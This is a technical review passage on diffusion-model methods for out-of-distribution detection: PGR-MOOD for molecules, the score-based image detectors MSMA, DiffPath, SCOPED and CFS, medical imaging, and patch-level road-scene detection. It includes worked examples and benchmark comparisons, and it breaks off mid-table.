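GR-MOOD needed many denoising steps to become accurate and had to repeat them for every molecule in the pool. The scores of normal and OOD molecules also overlapped heavily. Shen and colleagues attribute the overlap to shared parts such as benzene rings, which make molecules' embeddings similar, and to reconstructions that stayed too close to the input instead of drifting towards the training data. Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, use the term "reconstruction shortcut" for cases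 where a model rebuilds simple OOD inputs too well.

### Measuring how well two molecules match

The second system, PGR-MOOD, compares graphs directly instead of comparing embeddings. The atoms in a graph have no fixed order, so the comparison has to work out which atoms of one molecule correspond to which atoms of the other. The Fused Gromov-Wasserstein (FGW) distance finds the matching under which the two molecules agree best, and measures the disagreement that remains:

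FGW(G₁, G₂) = min over π of Σ_{i,j,k,l} [α (A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α) ‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] π_ik π_jl

Here i and j are atoms of the first molecule, and k and l are atoms of the second. The first term is positive when i and j share a bond but k and l do not, or the reverse. The second term measures how different atoms i and k are. The matching π specifies how much of atom i corresponds to atom k. All atoms in a molecule have equal weights that add up to 1, and an atom's weight can be split between several partners, so the molecules can have different numbers of atoms. The constant α (unrelated to the α in the noise formulas) sets the balance between bonds and atoms. Shen and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.7 and got the best results with 0.5.

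Two small examples show what the distance measures, with hydrogen atoms left out and X recording only each atom's element. Ethane is then two bonded carbons, and methanol is a carbon bonded to an oxygen. Their bonds match, but half of the weight is on a pair of different elements with a squared difference of 2, so the distance is 0.5 × ½ × 2 = 0.5. Propane and cyclopropane both have three carbons, but cyclopropane's ring has one more bond than propane's chain. That bond fills two more of the nine cells in A, so the distance is 0.5 × 2/9, or about 0.11.

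Computing the distance takes more work for larger molecules. For two molecules of 25 atoms, the sum has 25⁴ = 390,625 terms. For two molecules of 50 atoms, it has 6.25 million, 16 times as many. A program can rearrange the sum into matrix products, so that the number of operations grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, but doubling the size of both molecules still multiplies the work by about eight. The program also has to repeat the calculation many times while it searches for the best matching.

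### Making the prototypes

A good prototype should be close to normal molecules and far from OOD ones. No OOD molecules are available during preparation, so the system has to make its own. It works as follows:

1. The system alters the weights of the diffusion model slightly. It replaces each layer's weights θ with θ(I + λP), where I is the identity matrix, P is a perturbation matrix and λ sets the strength. The altered model produces molecules that deviate from the original data, and these serve as stand-ins for OOD molecules.
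2. It takes a batch of 128 training molecules, picks one at random and adds between 1 and 10 steps of noise to it.
3. It denoises that molecule while steering it towards the batch and away from the stand-ins.
4. It stores the result as a prototype and moves on to the next batch.

The steering in step 3 uses a guidance loss:

L_guide = average FGW distance to the batch − average FGW distance to the stand-ins

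The networks in GDSS estimate the score function, which gives the direction of change that would make a noisy molecule more like the training data. At each denoising step, the system subtracts the gradient of L_guide from this estimate. Each step therefore moves the molecule towards the training data in general and in the direction that lowers L_guide.

The system checks a new molecule without denoising. It measures the molecule's FGW distance to every prototype, inverts each distance to get a similarity, and uses the highest similarity as the score. If even the closest prototype is a poor match, the system classifies the molecule as OOD.

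### What the preparation costs and saves

For example, 10,000 training molecules in batches of 128 would give 79 prototypes, the last from a batch of 16. Each test molecule would then need 79 distance computations, which can all run in parallel, unlike the denoising steps of GR-MOOD.

Preparing the prototypes takes at most 790 denoising steps, about as many as GR-MOOD would use on eight molecules if it needed 100 steps for each. The steering probably takes more computation than the denoising. With ten steps per prototype, the system measures the distance to each of the 10,000 training molecules ten times, for a total of 100,000 distances, plus the distances to the stand-ins. Checking about 1,270 new molecules takes the same number, but the preparation also has to compute gradients. The preparation adds relatively little computation for a pool of a million molecules, but it would make little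 sense for a pool of a few hundred.

The number of prototypes grows in proportion to the size of the training set. There would be 782 prototypes with 100,000 training molecules and 7,813 with a million. The length of a denoising chain doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so with a large enough training set, comparing a molecule with the prototypes could take longer than reconstructing it.

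The list of prototypes can probably be much shorter. Shen and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 prototypes on two datasets, and accuracy hardly changed. With 16 prototypes instead of 79, the check in the example would need about a fifth of the computation. Each prototype then has to cover a larger batch, which takes more memory during preparation.

Shen and colleagues also compared running times with GOOD-D, an earlier graph detector. GOOD-D learns the patterns of normal graphs through contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same graph. At test time, PGR-MOOD was much faster than GR-MOOD but slightly slower than GOOD-D, which scores a molecule directly with its trained network. PGR-MOOD used the least memory of the three because it only has to load the prototypes.

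PGR-MOOD also took less time to train than the other two, though this may be due more to GOOD-D's slow training than to the use of prototypes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared 18 graph detectors in *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection* and found that most of the end-to-end methods reached their best results quickly, but GOOD-D was one of two exceptions.

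### How accurate it is

The tests used two public benchmarks, DrugOOD and GOOD. Both separate normal from OOD molecules by scaffold (the molecule's core structure) or by size, and DrugOOD also separates them by assay (the laboratory test behind the measurement). IC50 and EC50 are standard measures of a drug's potency, and HIV and PCBA are collections of molecules. The table gives the AUROC for each split.

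| Split | GR-MOOD | GOOD-D | PGR-MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD IC50, scaffold | 0.788 | 0.854 | 0.916 |
| DrugOOD IC50, size | 0.685 | 0.916 | 0.938 |
| DrugOOD IC50, assay | 0.619 | 0.814 | 0.837 |
| DrugOOD EC50, scaffold | 0.712 | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| DrugOOD EC50, size | 0.738 | 0.925 | 0.977 |
| DrugOOD EC50, assay | 0.602 | 0.652 | 0.867 |
| GOOD HIV, scaffold | 0.612 | 0.624 | 0.856 |
| GOOD HIV, size | 0.697 | 0.722 | 0.884 |
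| GOOD PCBA, scaffold | 0.701 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| GOOD PCBA, size | 0.715 | 0.783 | 0.838 |
| Average | 0.687 | 0.797 | 0.885 |

PGR-MOOD had the highest AUROC of the eight methods tested on every split. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.9 points on the PCBA scaffold split to 16.2 points on the HIV size split.

GR-MOOD did much worse. Its AUROC was lower than GOOD-D's on all ten splits, although Shen and colleagues describe the two as comparable. Its false-positive rate was lower than GOOD-D's on four splits. Reconstructing every molecule was the slowest and least accurate of the three options.

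Even PGR-MOOD would be hard to use at a strict threshold. Its false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was above 60% on five of the ten splits. Shen and colleagues don't state which kind of molecule counts as positive, so these high rates could mean either many false alarms or many missed OOD molecules. The rate was only 15% to 17% on PCBA, so it depends heavily on the data.

### Where the improvement comes from

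Shen and colleagues removed parts of PGR-MOOD one at a time to see how much each contributed. In the test without FGW, they scored molecules by the cosine similarity of embeddings, as GR-MOOD does. The table shows how many points AUROC fell after each removal.

| Dataset | No pull towards training molecules | No push away from stand-ins | No FGW in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD EC50 | 4.57 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
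| DrugOOD IC50 | 5.14 | 1.75 | 1.24 |
| GOOD HIV | 3.26 | 2.58 | 0.54 |
| GOOD PCBA | 5.89 | 1.08 | 2.07 |

They write that FGW matters more than the push away from stand-ins on all datasets and across metrics. This is true of all four datasets by the area under the precision-recall curve, of three by the false-positive rate, and only of PCBA by AUROC.

Scoring with FGW has only a small effect on AUROC, so the check could run with less computation. GR-MOOD and PGR-MOOD differ by about 20 points on average, but going back to cosine similarity for scoring lowers AUROC by only about one point. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the prototypes, although FGW still helped to make them in this test. An operator could compute the prototypes' embeddings once and store them. Each new molecule would then need one pass through a small network and 79 quick comparisons, instead of 79 searches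 for the best matching. The area under the precision-recall curve would fall by 3 to 5 points, which may be acceptable for a first pass over a very large pool.

### When the prototypes don't fit the data

A reconstruction starts from the input, so it can adapt to an unusual molecule. Stored prototypes don't change with the input, which prevents OOD molecules from shifting the result towards themselves, but also means that rare normal molecules don't benefit from a reference that adapts to them.

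If 1% of the training molecules share an unusual ring system, a batch of 128 contains about one of them. That molecule contributes less than 1% of the average distance that steering is meant to reduce, so the prototype will hardly move towards it. Taking the greatest similarity over all the prototypes doesn't help much, because every batch is a similar mixture. A rare molecule could still be the random starting point of a prototype, but with 79 prototypes this would happen less than once on average. The check may therefore flag such molecules as OOD even though the training data contained about a hundred of them.

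Grouping the training molecules by similar structure before making the batches might solve this, since each group would then get its own prototype. *Learning to Explore* (2026), a newer graph detector that also makes artificial outliers, sorts graphs into eight clusters. Shen and colleagues didn't try grouping. They found that two prototypes work about as well as 16. Two molecules can hardly represent every kind of drug in a dataset, so the score may depend mostly on coarse properties, such as which elements a molecule contains.

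Rare molecules can also be the most valuable ones in a pool. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* (2025) scores each molecule by how badly a model reconstructs it, a measure called unfamiliarity. This score predicted how reliable a classifier would be across more than 30 datasets. The researchers also used it to choose molecules for laboratory tests against two enzymes, and found seven active compounds with limited similarity to the training molecules. A filter that discarded everything far from its prototypes might have rejected those compounds.

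The stand-ins are another weak point. Changing a model's weights at random may well produce distorted molecules, whereas the OOD molecules in a real pool are usually plausible drugs of another kind. The stand-ins could also be misleadingly small, since the underlying model learned from the small molecules in QM9. Steering a prototype away from obviously wrong molecules does little to separate it from subtly different ones. Wang and colleagues found that most graph detectors have more trouble with OOD graphs that resemble the normal ones. With the BZR dataset as the normal data, GOOD-D's AUROC was 0.993 when the OOD molecules came from a different dataset and 0.875 when they came from another class within BZR. However, poor stand-ins would not ruin PGR-MOOD, because removing the push away from them altogether lowered its AUROC by less than 3 points.

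This kind of check can miss differences in molecular shape. The graph records which atoms are bonded but not where they are in space, so two molecules with the same bonds but different shapes have a distance of zero unless the atom descriptions record the difference. Graber and colleagues say that most OOD detectors for graphs neglect this geometry, which matters for determining how a drug fits into a protein.

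What counts as normal can also change. If a research team moves on to a new family of compounds, the old prototypes will fit them badly and the check will flag more and more valid molecules. Updating the check takes fairly little compute, because 128 new training molecules give one more prototype after at most ten steered denoising steps. But a new prototype can only raise a molecule's greatest similarity, so with a fixed threshold, every addition makes the check more permissive for OOD molecules as well as normal ones. The operator has to reset the threshold after each update and delete prototypes of compounds that no longer count as normal. The published tests used fixed datasets, so they don't show how quickly accuracy would decline.

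Wang and colleagues tested what happens when OOD graphs get into the training data by mistake. Most detectors became less accurate as the share of OOD graphs grew. The test did not include PGR-MOOD, but its averaging, which neglects rare valid molecules, should also give it some protection against rare OOD ones.

### Later comparisons

There is little independent evidence on PGR-MOOD. Wang and colleagues, some of whom also developed PGR-MOOD, left it out of their benchmark because it relies on a model pretrained for one particular domain. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) does not include it among the six graph detectors it lists as the current leading designs. In *SpectralGap*, Gu, Qiao and Li cite Shen and colleagues' work on PGR-MOOD but compare their method with GOOD-D and three other detectors instead.

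The benchmark also raises doubts about the baseline. On five of the six DrugOOD splits, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC for GOOD-D that was 24 to 41 points lower than Shen and colleagues had reported. For IC50 molecules split by size, it was 0.507 instead of 0.916. On the sixth DrugOOD split and both HIV splits, the two papers' figures are within two points of each other. Wang and colleagues used only 1,000 training molecules per split, which may explain part of the gap, but they also chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, which should have raised GOOD-D's scores. GOOD-D's results on DrugOOD evidently depend a lot on the set-up, and the same could be true of PGR-MOOD's.

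A much simpler method did well on some of the same splits. It counts the patterns of neighbouring atoms in each molecule (a Weisfeiler-Leman graph kernel) and passes the result to a one-class support vector machine, which scores a new molecule by its similarity to a selection of stored training molecules. This makes it a reference-set detector too, but it needs no diffusion model or other neural network. Its AUROC was 0.908 on IC50 sizes and 0.885 on IC50 scaffolds, not far below the 0.938 and 0.916 that PGR-MOOD achieved in its own tests. But it did slightly worse than guessing on EC50 assays and HIV scaffolds, at 0.484 and 0.447, while PGR-MOOD scored above 0.85 on both.

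An obvious missing test is to run PGR-MOOD with real training molecules in place of the generated prototypes. Each prototype starts as a training molecule with at most ten steps of noise added, so it may end up similar to a real one. If real molecules worked nearly as well, preparation would need no denoising either.

Few later detectors have replaced reconstruction with stored prototypes. The factory-inspection detector described earlier also stores prototypes, but only to guide the reconstruction, so it still denoises every input. Gu and colleagues adjust the embeddings of an existing graph network, using the two largest eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph's edges. Their method needs neither prototypes nor reconstruction, takes little computation and requires no extra training. With one such network, it raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.986 for separating two sets of molecules.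 Graber and colleagues run a diffusion model on every input, but they measure the input's path to noise instead of reconstructing the input.

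## Scoring an input without reconstructing it

A check doesn't have to finish the reconstruction, or even start it. Each evaluation of the denoising network already gives an estimate of the score function, which points towards the training data:

score at x_t ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

This estimate tends to differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Detectors that use it directly need about ten evaluations or fewer, and on the usual image tests they do at least as well as detectors that reconstruct the image.

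### Why one noise level is not enough

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced an early detector of this kind, MSMA. It uses the length of the score, also called its norm. If p(x) is the density of the training data at x, then

‖∇ log p(x)‖ = ‖∇p(x)‖ / p(x)

The score is the slope of the density divided by the density, so it should be long for an unfamiliar input, where the density is low. The exception is an input on top of a small, isolated peak in the density. The slope there is zero, so the score is short, as it is for a normal input.

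Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example. Most of the data lies around 10, with a thin scatter of outliers around 30 and a small cluster of them around 50. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 blurs the density, but not enough for the main cluster to reach the one at 50, so the outliers there keep short scores. A standard deviation of 20 is enough, and their scores become longer. But it also makes some of the outliers near 30 look normal, so no single noise level catches both groups.

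MSMA runs the network at ten noise levels and records ten norms for each image. It fits a simple density model, such as a mixture of Gaussians, to the norms of normal images and flags any image whose ten norms are improbable under that model. The ten evaluations don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once.

### Following an image to noise

MSMA needs a separate diffusion model for each kind of normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) presents DiffPath, a detector intended to use one model for many kinds. DiffPath runs the DDIM sampler in reverse for ten steps, until the image is close to pure noise, and follows the path the image takes. DDIM is deterministic, so every image has exactly one path.

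The size of the network's output at each step shows how fast the image is moving along its path. The change in the output from one step to the next shows how sharply the path bends. Heng and colleagues estimate the bending with a simple difference:

∂_t ε ≈ [ε_θ(x_{t+Δt}, t + Δt) − ε_θ(x_t, t)] / Δt

Both outputs are already available from the path, so this takes no further evaluations. (The full curvature has two more terms, which would roughly double the cost. Heng and colleagues left them out because the difference alone worked well.)

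The theoretical argument for using paths starts from a proof that the divergence between two distributions equals a weighted sum, along the path, of the squared differences between their scores. Using this result directly would require separate models of the normal and abnormal data, and nobody has a model of the abnormal data. Heng and colleagues replace both with a single model trained on other data, a step they support with experiments but don't prove. Models trained on ImageNet photographs or on faces brought most unseen images close to pure noise, although traces of the original sometimes remained visible.

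The proof also doesn't show whether abnormal inputs should have larger or smaller scores than normal ones. DiffPath therefore fits a density to the values of normal images and flags images with unusual values in either direction. This matters when distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, a task where many detectors fail. The likelihood that a diffusion model assigns to the image gave an AUROC of 0.091, because the simpler house numbers had higher likelihoods than the photographs. The total size of the scores along the path gave 0.856, and the path's total bending gave 0.965.

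A single-number score can miss obvious differences between inputs. DiffPath's one-number version did no better than chance at separating photographs from their negatives (AUROC 0.500), because changing the sign of every pixel value mirrors the path but leaves its lengths the same. Heng and colleagues' worked example has the same weakness. For data spread evenly around a mean a, the speed and the bending both equal ‖a‖e^(−t). Two means at the same distance from zero on opposite sides therefore give identical values however far apart they are, although Heng and colleagues write that the values differ more as two such distributions move apart.

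The recommended version keeps the signs by adding up powers of the individual values:

⟨v⟩_p = v_1^p + v_2^p + … + v_n^p

It computes this sum for p = 1, 2 and 3, once for the predicted noise and once for its rate of change, and adds the results over all steps. That gives six numbers per image, which a mixture of Gaussians fitted to normal images turns into an anomaly score. This version separated photographs from negatives with an AUROC of 0.994. It was better on average than the bending alone, but not on every pair. With the ImageNet model, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.856, while the bending alone reached 0.965.

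DiffPath took about 0.25 seconds per step for a batch of 256 small images on an A5000 GPU. Ten steps therefore take about 2.5 seconds, or about 100 images a second. At 64 by 64 pixels, each step took 0.94 seconds, so the ten-step rate falls to about 27 images a second.

Using more than 10 steps didn't help on average. Over 12 pairs of datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.929 with 5 steps, 0.931 with 10, 0.919 with 25 and 0.910 with 50. This is surprising, because smaller steps should give a more accurate estimate of the bending. Heng and colleagues leave the explanation to future work. Some individual pairs changed much more than the average, in both directions. Going from 5 steps to 50 lowered the AUROC for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.955 to 0.853, and raised it for house numbers against faces from 0.940 to 0.996. Evidently, a more accurate description of the path doesn't always help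 tell datasets apart. This is convenient for an operator, because using 5 steps instead of 10 halves the work and lowers the average AUROC by only 0.002.

The training data matters much more than the number of steps. The figure of 0.931 comes from a model trained on faces, and faces are also one of the three normal datasets in the test. A model trained on ImageNet, which shares no images with the test datasets, averaged 0.850. The face model's advantage came almost entirely from pairs that include faces. A network with random weights scored 0.501, so the method depends on what the network has learned.

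### Comparing the score with the curvature

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, reduced the number of evaluations further. DiffPath has to take its steps in order. SCOPED, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, examines the network at one or two separate noise levels and computes a ratio at each:

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

Here s is the score and κ is the curvature of the log-density, which measures how quickly the score changes around x. More precisely, κ is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p with respect to each pixel value.

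For data drawn from p, the numerator and the denominator have the same average. In one dimension, the score is s = p′/p, so p·s = p′. Integration by parts then gives

average of s² = ∫ p·s² dx = ∫ p′·s dx = −∫ p·s′ dx = average of κ

Barkley and colleagues expect T to be close to 1 for typical data and to differ from 1 for unusual data. Equal averages don't guarantee that T is close to 1 for each input, but the random variations largely cancel out over thousands of pixel values.

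The Gaussian distribution shows this exactly. For d independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the score is −x/σ² and the curvature is d/σ², so

T(x) = ‖x‖² / (dσ²)

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072 values. The standard deviation of T is then √(2/3,072), or about 0.026, and about 95% of samples have a T between 0.95 and 1.05. A point twice as far from the centre as usual has T = 4. The centre has T = 0. The density is highest there, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell around it. A detector based on density would therefore score the centre as the most normal input possible, while one based on T would correctly flag it as unusual. This may partly explain why likelihood works so badly on plain, simple images.

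The numerator takes one network evaluation. The denominator is harder to compute because it is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of J, a 3,072 × 3,072 table of derivatives. Computing every diagonal entry separately would take 3,072 more calculations, each of which takes about as much computation as an evaluation. SCOPED instead uses Hutchinson's estimate, which draws a random vector v, for example one whose entries are +1 or −1, and computes v·(Jv). The Jacobian-vector product Jv measures how the network's output changes when its input moves slightly in the direction v, and a program can compute it without building the table.

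A table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) shows why it works. The table's trace is 5. With v = (1, 1), the estimate is 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7. With v = (1, −1), it is 3 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 3. The off-diagonal entries change sign with v and cancel on average, so the mean of 7 and 3 is 5, the correct trace. A single estimate can be far from the trace, but Barkley and colleagues report that one random vector is often enough for images.

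SCOPED makes its noisy copies directly from the input with the noising formula, so all its evaluations can run in parallel. The standard version uses two noise levels, t = 1 and t = 300, which takes two forward passes and two Jacobian-vector products. Barkley and colleagues count a Jacobian-vector product as about one forward pass, so the total is about four passes. They describe the reduction over earlier methods as an order of magnitude. This is true compared with reconstruction, but DiffPath and MSMA take ten passes, so the reduction compared with them is only a factor of 2.5. They published no timings, but the delay should be clearly shorter than DiffPath's and probably no shorter than MSMA's, whose passes can also run in parallel.

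In practice, T varies between datasets, models and noise levels and is not always near 1, so SCOPED fits a smooth density to the values from normal data, as DiffPath does. It uses the more abnormal of the results from the two noise levels as the anomaly score.

The method also works on data other than images. In tests on simulated robots, Barkley and colleagues trained a diffusion model on records of a robot's movements under one control program and tested it on records from another. In one set of tasks, the AUROC was 1.000 for all ten comparisons, even when the two programs had learned the same task and differed only in their random starting point. Such sensitivity could be a problem in practice, because the check might flag a different program that works just as well.

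### Accuracy for a given number of evaluations

Barkley and colleagues compared these detectors on nine pairs of datasets, with CIFAR-10, house numbers and faces as normal data. They took the results for the other methods from Heng and colleagues, who had re-run DDPM-OOD, LMD and MSMA. The last two columns show the results for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and against CIFAR-100.

| Detector | Passes per image | Can all passes run at once? | Mean AUROC | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
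|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | No, long chains | 0.868 | 0.992 | 0.604 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | No, several chains | 0.742 | 0.390 | 0.536 |
| MSMA | 10 | Yes | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.615 |
| DiffPath (face model) | 10 | No, one chain | 0.918 | 0.910 | 0.590 |
| SCOPED (face model) | 2, plus 2 Jacobian-vector products | Yes | 0.892 | 0.814 | 0.477 |

The two detectors that rebuild the image, DDPM-OOD from many noise levels and LMD by filling in masked squares, need the most computation and have the lowest averages. MSMA, the oldest method in the table, has the highest average. The reconstruction methods came later and need more computation, so newer methods have not consistently needed less. MSMA, DDPM-OOD and LMD have an advantage in this comparison because each had a separate model for each normal dataset, while DiffPath and SCOPED shared one face model.

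All five did poorly at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and SCOPED was slightly worse than guessing. Its result depends heavily on the noise level. Its AUROC on this pair was 0.768 at t = 1 alone and 0.756 at t = 200, but only 0.460 at t = 300. Choosing t = 200 would not solve the problem, because the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces is only 0.280 at that level, compared with 0.867 at t = 300. Using the best level for each pair would raise SCOPED's average AUROC from 0.892 to 0.944, but would require knowing the abnormal data in advance.

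Barkley and colleagues chose t = 300 using only normal images, because about 95% of the signal remains at that level. They contrast this with DiffPath, whose settings were tuned on OOD benchmarks. Their rule is loose, so someone else might choose a nearby level. Pairing t = 1 with t = 200 gives an average of 0.844, and pairing it with t = 400 gives 0.874.

The result on CIFAR-100 also depends on a correction that has little to do with curvature. SCOPED multiplies T by the sign of the sum of the score's components, which in effect adds a second measurement, similar to DiffPath's sum of first powers. In a run without this correction, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 0.468 to 0.863, but the AUROC for faces against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.924 to 0.602, and the overall average fell from 0.892 to 0.870.

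Better results on this pair seem to take more evaluations. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) lists a published AUROC of 0.880 for *EigenScore*, which uses 300 evaluations. Detectors built on classifiers also do well here without a diffusion model. Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and two similar collections of photographs as the abnormal data. DiffPath's average AUROC was 0.607, while a method that measures distances between a classifier's features reached 0.907. Unlike diffusion models, such classifiers usually need labelled training images.

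### Why the re-tests disagree

The table lists an AUROC of 0.390 for DDPM-OOD at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, but Graham and colleagues originally reported 0.979. The method's ranking therefore depends on which figure is right.

Heng and colleagues write that they used the official code and public models where possible. They report 350 evaluations, but not the starting noise levels or the exact distance measure. The smaller number of evaluations can't explain the gap, since a similar cut lowered Graham and colleagues' results by only about 3 points on average.

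The distance measure is a much more likely explanation. The original result depended on the perceptual measure LPIPS. Without it, Graham and colleagues got 0.402, almost the same as the 0.390 in the re-test. A second re-test, by Rouzoumka and colleagues, used only squared error and got 0.132 and 0.124 with two different networks, both trained on CIFAR-10. So leaving out LPIPS is enough to produce a result below 0.5. However, Heng and colleagues may have included it, because their summary of DDPM-OOD mentions perceptual quality. It is also unclear why the second re-test's results were so far below 0.402, though its networks and sampler were different too.

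Using Graham and colleagues' original figures for three of the nine pairs (CIFAR-10 against house numbers, CIFAR-10 against faces, and faces against house numbers) raises DDPM-OOD's average from 0.742 to 0.851, which is still below the averages of all three methods that don't reconstruct the input.

Those methods also did worse when other researchers tested them. Rouzoumka and colleagues gave every detector the same diffusion networks, noise levels and data, and averaged the results over 12 pairs. They used two network designs, so each cell for their re-test has two figures. The published averages come from Heng and colleagues. CFS is Rouzoumka and colleagues' own detector.

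| Detector | Passes in the re-test | Published average | Re-test, networks trained on CIFAR-10 | Re-test, networks trained on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 10 | 0.945 | 0.792 and 0.796 | 0.881 and 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.931 | 0.778 and 0.792 | 0.829 and 0.776 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.746 | 0.550 and 0.559 | 0.581 and 0.575 |
| CFS | 1 | – | 0.887 and 0.916 | 0.908 and 0.928 |

In the re-test, MSMA no longer had a separate network for each normal dataset, which probably explains much of its fall. The re-test also simplified DiffPath by reducing each step to one average and using a simpler density model, so it may understate what DiffPath can do. Rouzoumka and colleagues could not get a controlled re-run of SCOPED, so there is no similar check on its figures.

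CFS needs only one pass through the denoising network because it scores the image from the network's internal activations. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the network and records the activations of two layers. For each channel, it takes the mean and standard deviation over the image. The anomaly score measures how far these values are from those of normal images, relative to their usual variation. A hundred normal images are enough to set it up. The noise level has to be low, because at high noise the AUROC was about 0.50.

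A test with a third network suggests that the activations contain information that the output loses. With the same single pass, comparing the network's one-jump guess with the original image gave an average of 0.778, while the activations of a late layer gave 0.891. But CFS doesn't solve the hard cases either. With the networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.635 and 0.665 against CIFAR-100, and 0.524 and 0.468 against faces. (Some of the same researchers also developed *GEPC*, which checks whether the network's predictions stay consistent when an image is flipped or rotated. It takes eight passes and averaged 0.616 and 0.774 in the re-test with CIFAR-10 networks.)

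### When resizing gives the answer away

A detector can also get a misleadingly high AUROC because of how the test images were resized. DiffPath's ImageNet model takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, while CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 and the face photographs are larger than 64 by 64. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images and shrinking the faces to fit would blur only the CIFAR-10 images, so the detector could separate the two sets by blur alone.

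Heng and colleagues measured the effect of inconsistent resizing. With it, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 0.999. When they shrank the faces to 32 by 32 before enlarging both sets to 64 by 64, so that both were equally blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.502, no better than guessing. For CIFAR-10 against photographs of textures, it fell from 0.999 to 0.841. The average over all 12 pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850.

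With inconsistent resizing, the ImageNet model would have seemed better than the face model, whose correct average is 0.931. Anyone comparing published detectors therefore needs to know how the images were resized. Similarly, if a hospital or website using such a check starts to receive smaller images and enlarges them to fit, the check may flag all of them because they are blurry. It may also miss unusual images that are as sharp as the normal ones.

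### Five steps for medical images

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* applies DiffPath's approach to medical images of 128 by 128 pixels. Its detector follows the diffusion path for five steps, adds up the predicted noise and its rate of change, and combines the sizes of the two totals into one number. It then uses a density fitted to normal validation images to determine whether that number is unusual.

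Scoring an input without reconstructing it took 55 milliseconds on an H100 GPU, using five evaluations. A diffusion detector that reconstructs the image took 940 milliseconds, using 100. The time per evaluation is similar, at 11 and 9.4 milliseconds, so nearly all of the 17-fold speedup comes from using fewer evaluations.

The faster check was also more accurate on average than reconstruction in two kinds of test using six medical datasets. When the abnormal images came from the same dataset but showed a disease or category missing from the training data, the average AUROC was 0.833 for the faster check and 0.758 for reconstruction. When the abnormal images came from other datasets, the averages were 0.937 for the faster check and 0.774 for reconstruction. The models were trained on one large medical dataset and applied to the others without retraining.

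The averages include some weak results. For missing categories of tissue, the AUROC was 0.646, while an energy-based detector trained with synthetic abnormal examples reached 0.834. When COVID-19 scans were the normal data, the AUROC against other datasets was 0.707, compared with 0.877 for another detector that follows the path to noise.

The choice of training data had a large effect, as it did with DiffPath. The table shows the AUROC for detecting missing categories in two of the datasets.

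| Diffusion model trained on | Blood cells | Pneumonia X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.597 | 0.456 |
| Blood cells | 0.886 | 0.738 |
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 0.896 | 0.868 |
| Several medical datasets combined | 0.775 | 0.597 |

Training on one large, uniform medical dataset worked best for medical images. Training on ordinary photographs worked poorly, and mixing many kinds of medical image also reduced accuracy. A model trained on blood-cell images needed about 10,000 of them to come close to the model trained on roughly 90,000 tissue slides when tested on blood cells. A hospital with fewer than about 10,000 images may do better with an existing medical model.

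The method is faster than reconstruction but gives only one anomaly score for the whole image. Comparing a reconstruction with the original can also show a doctor where they differ.

### Checking a road scene patch by patch

A car needs to know where an unfamiliar object is, not only that one is in view. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) presents DOoD, a detector that scores each small patch of the image separately. For each patch, DOoD uses a list of features from a segmentation network, which is often part of a car's vision system and labels each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

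It adds a known amount of noise to a patch's features and asks a small diffusion network to estimate that noise. Since DOoD added the noise itself, it can compare the estimate with the correct answer. MSMA, DiffPath and SCOPED don't make this comparison and use only what the network predicts. The measure is the angle between the true noise ε and the estimate:

e_t = −(ε_θ(x_t, t) · ε) / (‖ε_θ(x_t, t)‖ ‖ε‖)

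A perfect estimate gives −1, and worse estimates give higher values. DOoD repeats this at the 25 lowest noise levels, from t = 1 to t = 25, and adds up the results, giving more weight to the noisier levels. It then averages the total with the segmentation network's uncertainty. The diffusion network processes all patches and all 25 levels in one batch, so the levels don't have to run in sequence.

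The diffusion network is deliberately simple, built from linear layers, and processes only one patch at a time. A U-Net, the more usual design, also uses the neighbouring patches. Galesso and colleagues found that the U-Net could therefore fill in the inside of an unfamiliar object from its surroundings, so the object looked normal. They measured accuracy by average precision (AP), which has a maximum of 100 and is high when the detector ranks unfamiliar pixels above the others. On a set of road images with unexpected objects, AP was 84.7 with the simple network and 67.3 with the U-Net.

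The same features also allow a direct comparison with reconstruction. The table shows AP on three sets of images, using the best single noise level for each method. The third set contains varied indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Method | Passes | Road scenes with unexpected objects | Road scenes with pasted-in objects | Varied scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | t, in sequence | 84.6 | 71.1 | 42.4 |
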